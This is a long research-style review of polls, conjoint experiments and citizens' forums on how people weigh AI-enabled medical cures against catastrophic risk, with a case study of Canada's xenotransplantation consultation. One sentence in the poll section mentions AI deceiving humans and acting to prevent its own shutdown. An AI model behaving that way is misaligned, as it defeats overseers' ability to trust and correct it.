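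People are more comfortable with medical AI when a doctor stays involved. In Public First's poll, 37 percent of respondents supported using AI to diagnose patients. Support rose to 70 percent if a human doctor double-checked the result and to 61 percent if patients could choose whether to use the system, while two thirds were opposed if patients had no choice. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81 percent wanted both the AI and a human to read their scans, 14 percent wanted only the human and 3 percent wanted only the AI. These safeguards protect patients who use the tool, but they would not protect people exposed to a catastrophic risk from the same technology.

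Of these polls, the Future of Life Institute's pairs cures and extinction most closely. Respondents read a description of "expert-level" AI, which would perform as well as skilled professionals, and rated reasons for and against developing it. Eighty-three percent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop it, the highest share for any benefit. Since the institute wants to restrain AI, it had little motive to exaggerate this figure.

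Respondents were less enthusiastic about superhuman AI. Fifty-eight percent thought that "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to build it, and 22 percent thought it was a bad one. The drop from 83 percent has at least two possible causes, because the type of AI and the proposed benefit had both changed. Some people who would welcome a cure for cancer may not want death abolished, although much of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from ending ageing. The description of superhuman AI also mentioned critics who warn of "extreme risks", whereas the earlier description used the phrase "significant risks".

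Sixty-six percent considered potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. At least 24 percent must therefore have accepted both this reason and the medical reason for building it. The pollsters did not ask these people which reason should outweigh the other, and gave no probability for either outcome.

The institute's poll also links knowledge of AI with worry about it. Among people who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 79 percent saw extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those with low scores. But respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Those answers may well be correct, but people who give them are likely to be worried already, so the test partly measured worry.

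### AI researchers and the public

AI researchers see more good in AI than the public does. In the summer of 2024, a University College London team surveyed 4,260 researchers in 92 countries who had published papers on AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) compares their answers with a 2023 survey of the British public.

| View | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
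|---|---|---|
| The benefits outweigh the risks or balance them | 87% | 57% |
| The risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The largest gap is in the last row, where more than a third of the British public saw no possible benefit from AI. People with that view would not expect to lose anything by slowing it down. Many Europeans took a similar view of genetically modified food in the 1990s. If people want to slow AI because they see no benefit in it, evidence that it has produced a useful drug might change more minds than assurances about safety.

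An earlier survey by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, grouped people by how they saw the risks and benefits of AI. About 41 percent of AI scientists thought both were high, compared with 21 percent of the public.

The researchers and the public largely agreed on harms, with both putting disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime at the top of a list of negative effects. Asked to name the one thing that worried them most, only 3 percent of the researchers mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that such threats get too much attention.

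This survey result is weaker evidence than it looks about how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. A researcher who believed there was a 5 percent chance of extinction could still name disinformation because it is already happening. Another 11 percent named malicious use, which could include a bioweapon. O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask researchers for the probability of extinction, because they think such questions hide how uncertain and divided the field is. They may be right, but without a probability estimate, nobody can compare a researcher's view with a risk cutoff.

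Researchers may also be more hopeful because they know what AI can do or because their careers depend on it. Fewer than 8 percent of those invited took part, and those who did may differ from the rest. They answered more than two years before the leading systems of late 2026 existed, and the British survey is older still. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against precise comparisons between a worldwide group and one country's public, although the British researchers in their sample answered similarly to the others.

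### Why "delays breakthroughs" is a weak test

No published poll of a representative sample appears to give respondents both a probability of catastrophe and a specific medical gain. Public First's 2024 poll did ask about probability, and about 22 percent of Americans thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction within a century. Their answers show how much risk they expected, which may be very different from how much they would accept.

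The closest thing to the missing question is an informal vote on a website. *Should we build ASI* asks visitors to imagine that experts know how to build artificial superintelligence and are confident about the possible results. In this scenario, there is a 90 percent chance of a utopia in which every disease has a cure, people live as long as they want and everyone is richer than the richest person today, and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. The system would be built only if most people voted yes.

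Visitors choose whether to vote, so their votes cannot show what the public thinks. The offer also combines cures with unlimited wealth, and a person might want one much more than the other. A 10 percent risk is far below the cutoff in Bostrom's simplest model, while Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk for a thousand-year life. A poll that put a similar question to a representative sample could show which of them is closer to public opinion.

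Until someone runs such a poll, the Axios Harris question about delaying breakthroughs is one of the nearest substitutes. But respondents could take "breakthroughs" to mean better video software as easily as a cancer drug, and "delaying" suggests that everyone will get the benefit eventually. For the retired teacher, a treatment that arrives five years late is no better than none. If the question said "people will die waiting," respondents would know that a delay involves deaths, which no later breakthrough can reverse.

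The question described the danger just as mildly. Respondents heard that fast development could bring "mistakes", which could mean anything from a chatbot's wrong answer to an engineered pandemic. A pollster who replaced "delays breakthroughs" with a mention of patients dying, but kept "mistakes", would bias the question towards fast development. If the question described both outcomes explicitly, support for slow development could rise or fall.

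Suppose a five-year delay would hold back treatments that save 10,000 lives a year, so that 50,000 people die waiting. If the delay lowers the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by 1 in 1,000, it prevents an expected 100,000 deaths and is worthwhile on a simple count of lives. If it lowers the chance by only 1 in 10,000, it prevents an expected 10,000 deaths, a fifth of the number who die waiting. The 77 percent who were willing to delay breakthroughs might have accepted both delays, only the first, or neither.

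## Survey experiments that vary benefits and risks

Survey experiments could show how long a delay people would accept, because researchers can give different respondents different numbers. Since 2019, researchers have run several survey experiments on AI and other new technologies, but most varied the features of a policy or the wording of a message and left out both the chance of a disaster and the number of lives a cure would save.

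### From choices to weights

Suppose researchers describe four medical AI programmes. Each saves either 10,000 or 50,000 lives a year and carries a yearly chance of either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000 of a disaster that kills 100 million people. Respondents see two different programmes at a time, drawn at random, and choose one. These invented figures show how often respondents chose each programme when it was one of the two shown.

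| | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Risk of 1 in 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 50,000 lives | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Saves 10,000 lives | 55% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Average | 65% | 35% | 50% |

Researchers call the averages in the last row and column marginal means, and the difference between two of them measures a feature's weight. Here the lower risk adds 30 percentage points to a programme's share of choices, and saving 40,000 more lives adds 25. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that the method assumes people get some unobserved utility from each combination of features and pick the one that gives them the most.

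Respondents in the invented results gave the risk less weight than they would have if they had counted only expected deaths. Someone who counted this way would always choose the lower risk, because a 1 in 1,000 chance means 100,000 expected deaths a year, twice as many as even the better programme saves. If everyone did so, the gap would be 67 points for risk and 33 points for lives, so risk would count twice as much as lives. In the invented results, it counts only 1.2 times as much.

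The table also cannot show whether people want any of the programmes, because a respondent who finds all four unacceptable still has to choose one from each pair.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to find out what people want from AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

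People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often. Government control and international rules each added only about 3 points. The preference for safety hardly varied by subject, at 12 points for the workplace and policing and 14 for warfare.

Respondents leaned towards safety more than the 12 points suggest, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. The published figures imply that when the aims differed, respondents chose safety about 61 percent of the time overall and about 65 percent of the time in the United States. Those shares are well below the 77 to 86 percent of Americans who chose caution in polls that mentioned slower development. Wording may explain much of the difference, since both aims in this experiment sounded attractive and neither came with a drawback.

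Many respondents seem to have had weak preferences. They chose the proposal that appeared first on the screen 56 percent of the time, so a proposal's position affected their choices almost as much as whether it prioritized safety. Randomizing the order kept this from distorting the results. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the findings were much the same without them.

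| Country | Lead of safety over innovation | Lead of government over firms | Lead of international over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 1 | 10 | −4 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries put safety first, but safety's lead in India and China is small enough to be due to chance. About a third of the world's people live in those two countries, so these results do not establish a worldwide preference for caution. The researchers suggest that people in India and China give more weight to economic growth. Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity.

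Before making their choices, respondents rated AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Safety had a much larger lead among those who leaned towards risk, those who found AI's effects unpredictable, and those who expected AI to affect them badly. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted all three patterns, but these are correlations, because people's opinions of AI can't be randomly assigned. Left-right politics made little difference.

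Social position mattered more. Among people with high incomes, university degrees and professional or managerial jobs, safety's lead was 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of these. The researchers had not planned this comparison. If the result holds up, the officials and executives who make decisions about AI may be less cautious than the public.

These findings do not show how people would weigh a cure against catastrophic risk. The survey described the benefits of AI as productivity, security and advantage in battle, and the phrase "technological innovation" does not bring any particular patient to mind. A person who ranks safety above a better military drone might not rank it above a drug for lung scarring.

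### Harms that a benefit can offset

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret 2022) describes an earlier experiment that came closer to setting real gains against real harms. In 2019, Ehret showed pairs of algorithms to 932 people in five countries and asked which one in each pair to prohibit. The algorithms differed in seven ways, including whether they threatened the jobs of people like the respondent and whether they created jobs elsewhere. The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance that people would prohibit an algorithm.

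| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 (somewhat high risk) |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

New jobs in society at large roughly made up for a threat to the respondent's own job, so people did not think only of themselves. Ehret also estimated the reaction to an algorithm that created jobs and threatened none, but discriminated, took data without consent, weighed people against money and was impossible to understand. Germans were still more likely than average to prohibit it, and the British leaned the same way.

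People might likewise refuse to accept a risk imposed on them without consent, even in exchange for cures. But a pandemic is very different from a privacy violation, and the evidence is thin. The samples averaged fewer than 200 people per country, all volunteers from online panels, and the Indian sample was mostly urban, educated and male. The survey also described the risk as "high" without giving a number.

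Hemesath and Tepe (2024) divided risk into more parts. Their conjoint experiment on self-driving cars involved nearly 3,500 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, and covered product safety, regulatory oversight, legal liability, ethical priorities, data protection and human supervision. They argue that people have separate preferences about each of these, and that the preferences depend on people's politics, their attitude to technology and their country's culture of innovation. If so, respondents may have understood "safety" in Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals differently, some as job security and others as human control of weapons.

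### Whether one fear displaces another

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second in both the United States and Britain.

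The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI catastrophes, one about AI's present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table compares people who read about catastrophes with people who read nothing.

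| Judgement | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

With this many comparisons, some will look important by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for that, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained clear. The −0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the usual standard of evidence and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

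The headlines made catastrophe seem somewhat more plausible and did not reliably reduce concern about anything else. Participants in every group still thought present harms more likely than catastrophes. The article's title is a little too confident, given the mixed results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones.

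Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another. One danger is more likely to crowd out another when they compete for something scarce, such as research money or a legislature's time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulation.

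Oddly, participants thought an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would matter about as much as the present harms. The rating scale may have been too short for some of them to express a difference. A person who gives widespread job losses an 8 can give human extinction no more than a 10, however much worse they think it is. Such ratings cannot show how many jobs or cures would be worth a given chance of disaster.

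The article also focuses on the distraction hypothesis. It does not report a test of the affect heuristic's prediction that hopeful headlines would make catastrophe seem less likely.

### How benefit and risk combine

Researchers can also ask people to rate many uses of AI and check which ratings are correlated. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from raising living standards to seeing humans as a threat. They asked each of 1,100 Germans to rate 15 of the statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

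The average risk and benefit ratings together accounted for 96.4 percent of the differences in value between the statements. Benefit had a weight of 0.71 and risk a weight of −0.50. If two statements seemed equally risky but one scored a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher for benefit, its overall value was about 0.71 standard deviations higher. Benefit counted about 1.4 times as much as risk. Gaskell and colleagues had found a similar imbalance in European attitudes to biotechnology.

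These are correlations, and the 96.4 percent is less impressive than it sounds because it describes averages over many people, which hide most individual disagreement. The affect heuristic could also be shaping all three ratings, in which case the benefit and risk scores would not explain the value score.

The risk score in this analysis measured personal risk. Brauner and colleagues also asked about harm to society but left those answers out, so the weight of 0.50 is weak evidence of how people would weigh a danger that everyone would share. People's ratings of a statement's likelihood were not significantly linked to how much they valued it. That is reasonable, since a cure is good news even if it is unlikely, but it means the ratings do not show a risk cutoff.

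Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared the public's answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. The experts saw more benefit and less risk. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit, so an expert and a member of the public could agree on an application's risks and benefits but still disagree about whether it was good. Better public information might therefore narrow the gap without closing it. The two groups were close on medical diagnosis and further apart on AI deciding court cases.

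People who see a benefit in a technology do not necessarily want looser rules for it. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021. Those who expected AI to be beneficial were more willing to see it used, but this expectation had no similar link to their views on how to govern it. The researchers inferred this from a statistical model rather than an experiment. If they are right, a successful AI-designed drug might increase demand for medical AI without weakening support for regulation.

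### Messages that people find compelling

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings about AI would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

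Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction did worst overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to an engineered virus, did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to concrete, personal threats and that campaigners should talk about those.

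The study asked respondents to judge which messages were compelling but did not give them a petition to sign, as Hoes and Gilardi did in their first experiment. Its results therefore don't show whether a compelling message would move people to act. The researchers' focus groups suggest that the difference matters, since people who worried deeply about their jobs rarely thought of political action and felt that it was up to them to retrain.

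The scores are also relative, so extinction, which came last among six themes, might still persuade more people than no message would. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can sharply lower a theme's average, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI and other causes, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work. But they take the risk of extinction seriously themselves and had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail.

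All 18 messages were about dangers, so the results can help a campaigner choose between warnings but don't show how well any of them would work against the promise of a cure.

### A health gain at a fixed risk

The closest thing to a direct test of the trade-off is an experiment on human enhancement, meaning implants and gene editing that could improve the body or mind. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) gave each of 5,556 American adults a description of one such technology, which would improve skin, strengthen resistance to lung infections or sharpen the mind. Some respondents read that it would restore normal function, and others that it would take people beyond normal. All read that there was a 1 in 100 chance of side effects, described to some as mild and to others as severe.

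About 53 percent of respondents said they would use the technology. Changing the side effects from a rash or nausea to nerve damage or serious immune reactions lowered that share by only about five percentage points. Describing the technology as going beyond normal lowered it by about the same amount.

Immordino and colleagues then asked people who refused a health or productivity technology how large a gain would change their minds. The largest health gain they could choose was ten extra years of healthy life. About 28 percent of everyone offered these technologies said no benefit would be enough. These people would accept no risk above zero, which the averages from a conjoint experiment would not show. The true share may be lower, because someone who wanted 20 extra years could not choose that answer.

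Enhancing people beyond normal raised this absolute refusal by about nine points, while severe side effects raised it by only 3.5. People who would welcome a cure for lung disease may therefore object on principle to the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model, whatever the risk.

Most people who would use the technology still wanted strict regulation. Most who would never use it did not want to stop others, and only about 6 percent of respondents favoured a ban. This tolerance makes sense when the side effects fall on the user, but the risk of a pandemic also falls on people who did not choose to take it.

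The researchers kept the risk at 1 in 100 because people interpret small probabilities inconsistently. That was sensible for their purpose, but it does not answer the central question. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) varied the risk in a game where players chose between safe and unsafe development. But the highest "private risk" a player could face was either 60 or 90 percent, thousands of times the odds at issue here.

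### The missing experiment

No survey experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have randomly varied both the probability of an AI catastrophe and the size of a medical gain. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Respondents could compare programmes that differ in five ways.

| Feature | What respondents might read |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people | 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100, or unknown |
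| Lives the new medicines would save each year | 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 |
| Who the patients are | A number alone, or the number and one patient's story |
| When the same medicines would arrive without the programme | In 5 years, in 20 years, or never |
| Who would bear the risk | Only countries that get the medicines, or everyone |

After each pair, respondents should also say whether they would allow each programme or prefer to have neither. Researchers can rank the programmes without this question, but they need it to see how approval falls as the risk rises and to estimate the highest risk people would accept. If 58 percent approved at 1 in 10,000 and 41 percent at 1 in 1,000, the typical respondent's limit would lie between those two risks.

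The most informative result would be how far the cutoff moves when the benefit grows. Suppose the cutoff is 1 in 10,000 when the medicines save 10,000 lives a year. If people count expected deaths, saving 50,000 lives a year should raise the cutoff fivefold, to 1 in 2,000. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, as Starr believed, the cutoff should rise 125-fold, to 1 in 80. If people barely notice the number of lives, as some of the psychological experiments suggest, it will hardly move.

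With 3,000 respondents judging six pairs each, every combination of a probability and a number of lives would appear about 2,000 times, enough to measure approval to within about three percentage points. The effect of a patient's story is probably much smaller than that of the odds, so the researchers would average over all the other features to detect it. They should also ask about age and health beforehand, to check whether people like the retired teacher accept more risk than healthy 20-year-olds.

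The hardest part would be making sure that people understood the odds. Immordino and colleagues asked respondents four simple questions about what they had just read, and excluded the 13 percent who got more than one wrong. Researchers could also check this by describing the same risk in two ways, telling half the respondents about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and the other half about a 5 percent chance over 50 years. If the second group were far less willing to accept the risk, the measured cutoff would depend heavily on the wording, and quoting it as a single number would be misleading.

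One group could read that the disaster would kill everyone, to test whether people treat extinction as a special kind of loss. Another could read that the programme is already running and decide whether to stop it, to test whether omission bias affects their decisions.

The answers would still be first reactions to a page of text. In the survey on engineered flu viruses, many people who had been unsure turned against the research after reading about it. A cutoff measured in a ten-minute survey could shift just as easily.

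## What people conclude after study and discussion

Most respondents in the polls and experiments on AI answered within minutes, often on a subject they had hardly thought about. The public might think differently after learning more. To find out, researchers have brought ordinary people together to study a technology, question experts and talk to one another. One such consultation, in Canada, considered transplanting animal organs into people, which might save patients' lives but might also start an epidemic. Forums on AI have so far dealt with much smaller dangers.

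### Fishkin's case for deliberative polling

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. He starts from the fact that voters gain little by studying a complicated subject, because a single voter has almost no influence over national policy. Most of them reasonably spend their time on other things. Fishkin wanted to know what the public would think if they had the time and a good reason to study the subject. Since a whole country cannot do that, a deliberative poll uses a random sample. If the sample resembles the country, its conclusions should be close to the ones the country would reach.

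*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University has run more than 150 deliberative polls. Participants answer a questionnaire, receive a briefing, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again. A control group answers the questionnaire both times but does not deliberate. If support for a law rises by nine points among participants and four in the control group, the deliberation probably caused about five of the nine points.

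A citizens' jury has perhaps 12 to 25 members, who question witnesses for a few days and then try to agree on a recommendation. A citizens' assembly may have 100 members or more, who meet over several weekends and vote on proposals they have often drafted themselves. Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to reach agreement, and they give their final answers privately, which protects people who might otherwise give way to a confident speaker. However, a minister may learn more from a jury's reasons and conditions than from a one-point shift on a poll's ten-point scale. The Cambridge review board of 1976 worked much like a jury, although a city official had picked its members.

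### Canada's consultation on animal organs

Xenotransplantation means transplanting living cells, tissues or organs from one species into another. In 2000, many Canadians were dying while waiting for human organs, and scientists hoped that pigs bred with human genes could provide an almost unlimited supply.

The danger was that an organ might carry an animal virus. Transplant patients take drugs that weaken their immune systems, so a virus could establish itself in a patient and then spread. According to the Government of Canada's *Revised Fact Sheet on Xenotransplantation*, the worst case would be a major new epidemic. One worry was porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs). These are part of the pig's DNA, so raising pigs in clean conditions cannot get rid of them. A patient could accept this danger in return for a kidney, but the patient's neighbours would also be exposed to it without benefiting.

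The Canadian Public Health Association's *Animal-to-human transplantation* (2001) describes how the consultation worked. In August 2000 the health minister, Allan Rock, announced that the government would pay the association, a non-governmental body, to consult the public independently. The association appointed a Public Advisory Group of 12 people, chaired by Heather Ross, who directed a heart transplant programme, and Robert Van Tongerloo, who ran a federation of humane societies. The group's main question was whether Canada should proceed with xenotransplantation and, if so, under what conditions.

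A polling firm first telephoned 1,519 adults. The advisory group then ran six citizen forums between March and July 2001, in Saskatoon, Halifax, Vancouver, Toronto, Quebec City and Yellowknife. For each forum, it wrote to 2,500 randomly chosen households. From the people who replied, a committee picked about 20 panellists, aiming for a mix of ages, occupations and languages, and of town and country residents. Aboriginal organisations chose four more for Yellowknife. Nobody who had worked on xenotransplantation could serve. The 107 panellists each received $100 and about eight hours of reading.

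On the first evening the participants watched a television documentary on the subject. The next day they questioned specialists in transplantation, infectious disease, law, ethics and animal welfare, as well as someone who had received a human organ. On the last day they worked out their positions with a facilitator.

The transplant specialists described the shortage of organs and the problem of rejection. The infectious disease specialists said that animal viruses had caused serious human illness before and that unknown viruses worried them most. They added, however, that breeders could raise pigs in isolation and doctors could monitor patients. The lawyers pointed out that patients normally have the right to withdraw from research. A patient with a pig's kidney and the patient's family might need lifelong monitoring, which would be hard to reconcile with Canadian law. One transplant recipient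 would have accepted an animal organ as the only hope of survival. Another thought that patients might need protection "from their own desperation".

### How the panels' views changed

Three forums had taken place when the advisory group decided to start measuring opinion before the experts spoke, so full before-and-after figures exist only for the later forums in Toronto, Quebec City and Yellowknife.

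| Who answered, and when | Yes, usually with conditions | No, or not yet | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone survey | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| Three forums, first evening (55 people) | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Same three forums, after the experts | 26 | 26 | 3 |
| Same three forums, at the end | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| All six forums, at the end (107 people) | 49 | 57 | 1 |

The advisory group called this a "dramatic shift" against proceeding. Opposition grew a great deal, but support in the three forums fell by only three people. Most of the increase in opposition is matched by a fall in the number who were unsure, as in the survey on engineered flu viruses. The telephone survey involved different people answering different questions, which makes the larger contrast with its results hard to interpret. Telephone respondents had to say yes or no, while panellists could attach conditions, and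 by the end every panellist who said yes had attached some. Nearly all of the change in the three forums' totals came on the day with the experts, and very little came on the final day of discussion.

Of the 57 opponents, 37 rejected xenotransplantation outright and 20 thought it was too soon. In their final statements, 82 percent of panellists mentioned the risk to health and 80 percent called for other ways to deal with the organ shortage. Some doubted that it could be right to put a much larger population at risk to help a few patients.

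Seventy-three panellists also completed a questionnaire afterwards, rating ways of meeting the need for organs from 1 to 10. Preventing disease scored 9.6, finding more human donors 9.4 and xenotransplantation 3.9. As in the economic models, a safer route to the same benefit made the risky one less attractive. But the panellists assumed that the safer routes would work, and campaigns for donors had not ended the shortage.

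Of the 73 people, 21 percent thought that the benefits outweighed the risks, yet 42 percent said that Canada should proceed. Some were apparently willing to allow carefully controlled trials before they were convinced that the benefits were greater, perhaps because trials would help settle the question. Fifty-nine percent would turn down an animal organ even as a last resort, so most were not refusing patients something they wanted for themselves. But most were imagining an illness they did not have, and someone with failing kidneys might answer differently.

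The panellists did not receive a probability of an epidemic because nobody knew it. The forums therefore show that many people wanted stricter conditions, but they do not show the highest risk those people would have accepted.

### A transplant researcher's objections

A transplant researcher who had spoken at the Halifax forum attacked the consultation in a medical journal in 2002. The researcher's first complaint was that the question was too vague, because transplanting a whole pig heart is very different from implanting a sealed capsule of animal cells to relieve a dying patient's pain. The panellists' answers support this objection. They rated the acceptability of animal cells at 5.6 out of 10 and animal organs at 4.2. The only two people in Vancouver who said yes would allow research on cells and tissues but not organs.

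The researcher also noticed how much the forums differed.

| Forum | Yes, with conditions | Not yet | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Halifax | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Vancouver | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Toronto | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Quebec City | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yellowknife | 14 | 0 | 9 |

If the panellists had decided independently and had the same leanings in every city, differences this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Without Vancouver, a narrow majority would have said yes. The researcher attributed the differences to the experts, who varied by city. At the three forums where one of the experts had helped draft Canada's proposed safety standard for xenotransplantation, 57 percent of panellists said yes, compared with 36 percent at the other three.

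This explanation is weaker than it seems. Yellowknife had no such expert, yet 14 of its 23 panellists said yes. In Quebec City only four of 16 were in favour on the first evening, before they had met any expert, and the number was the same at the end. In Vancouver six still said yes after hearing the experts, and the number fell to two during the final day of discussion. Even if the experts did make a difference, those who had helped write the standard might have been better informed, or just keener on the technology.

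Another complaint was that the organisers never explained the proposed standard in plain language, although many panellists worried about the lack of rules. A chart in their reading material mentioned that a draft existed, but only in half a sentence. The omission was serious because some opponents might have changed their minds if they had known what the rules would require.

The researcher grouped the panellists differently. Of the 106 who gave a final answer, 69 said either "yes, with conditions" or "not yet", so about two thirds could imagine accepting xenotransplantation one day. The advisory group's statement that most did not want to proceed in 2001 is also correct, because both majorities include the people who said "not yet".

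### What Canada did, and pig kidneys since

In January 2002 the advisory group recommended that Canada not proceed with xenotransplantation in people "at this time". It also recommended that laboratory research continue, that the government write strict rules for any future trials, and that it use citizen forums again for other complex subjects.

In an answer from March 2002 on openparliament.ca, the government said that every trial already needed Health Canada's approval and that nobody had applied for it, so the panellists' caution delayed no treatment that was ready for patients. According to the Government of Canada, officials then prepared studies of the risk, the law and the options for regulation before deciding whether to allow trials. The consultation may have had more effect on how officials worked. Jones and Einsiedel (2011), in *Institutional policy learning and public consultation*,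 report that participants in their research saw a broader move towards openness in policymaking and linked it to the forums. Einsiedel was not an outside evaluator, as she had been a member of the advisory group.

Patients now have much more to gain. *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive* (Kuta, 2026) reports that a pig kidney kept Tim Andrews off dialysis for 271 days. He later received a human kidney, the first time a pig kidney had served as a bridge to a human transplant. In November 2025 the American company United Therapeutics announced the first transplant in a clinical trial called EXPAND. According to NYU Langone Health, where the operation took place, scientists added six human genes to the pigs to help the body accept the kidney, and switched off four pig genes to reduce rejection and limit the organ's growth. A rival company, eGenesis, has FDA permission for a trial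 in 33 patients aged 50 to 70 and expects to start it in early 2027. *This company pioneered transplants with genetically modified pig organs* (Adkison, 2026) reports that United Therapeutics has also opened a third pig facility, in Texas, to produce organs commercially if regulators approve them.

Scientists have also reduced part of the risk. eGenesis breeds pigs with edits that inactivate the retroviruses in their DNA, which were among the Canadian panellists' main fears. But the pigs could still carry unknown viruses, and screening can miss known ones. In 2022 doctors found a pig virus in a man in Maryland who had received a pig's heart, although tests on the pig had not detected it.

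The *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper* accepts that xenotransplantation exposes the world's population to a remote risk of a new pandemic, and acknowledges that nobody has systematically consulted the public about the current trials. An infection that began with a patient in New York could reach Toronto within hours, regardless of what the Canadian panels had decided.

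A forum held today might reach a different conclusion from the Canadian panels. *Xenotransplantation challenges us as a society* (Kögel and Marckmann, 2020) describes a German citizens' conference that met over three weekends and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, provided that regulation was strict. Earlier consultations in Australia and the Netherlands had favoured a moratorium, as in Canada, while those in New Zealand and Switzerland had favoured continuing the research, according to *Engineering organs, hopes and hybridity*. Better science may explain why the German group was more favourable than the Canadian panels had been two decades earlier, but national attitudes or the choice of experts could also explain it. Nobody has repeated the same forum in one country to find out.

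### Deliberative polls on AI

In 2023 Meta worked with Fishkin's laboratory on a Community Forum about generative AI. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and each country had a separate control group. Participants met in 166 small, AI-moderated video discussions. Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the laboratory, reports that participants viewed AI's impact more positively afterwards, especially those who had known little about it. The views of people who used AI and people who did not also became more similar.

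Participants considered which sources a chatbot should draw on, whether it should remember past conversations, how human it should seem and whether people should be free to use one for romance. None of these topics involves a risk of mass death or a cure. Participants were more optimistic about AI after the weekend, but that does not show they would accept a higher risk of an engineered pandemic.

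In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held another deliberative poll on AI, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67. The poll, reported in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, was about a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home. Participants discussed health care in terms of whether an algorithm might treat a patient unfairly. The law does not cover generative AI, and participants did not discuss how fast AI should advance or whether it might cause a catastrophe.

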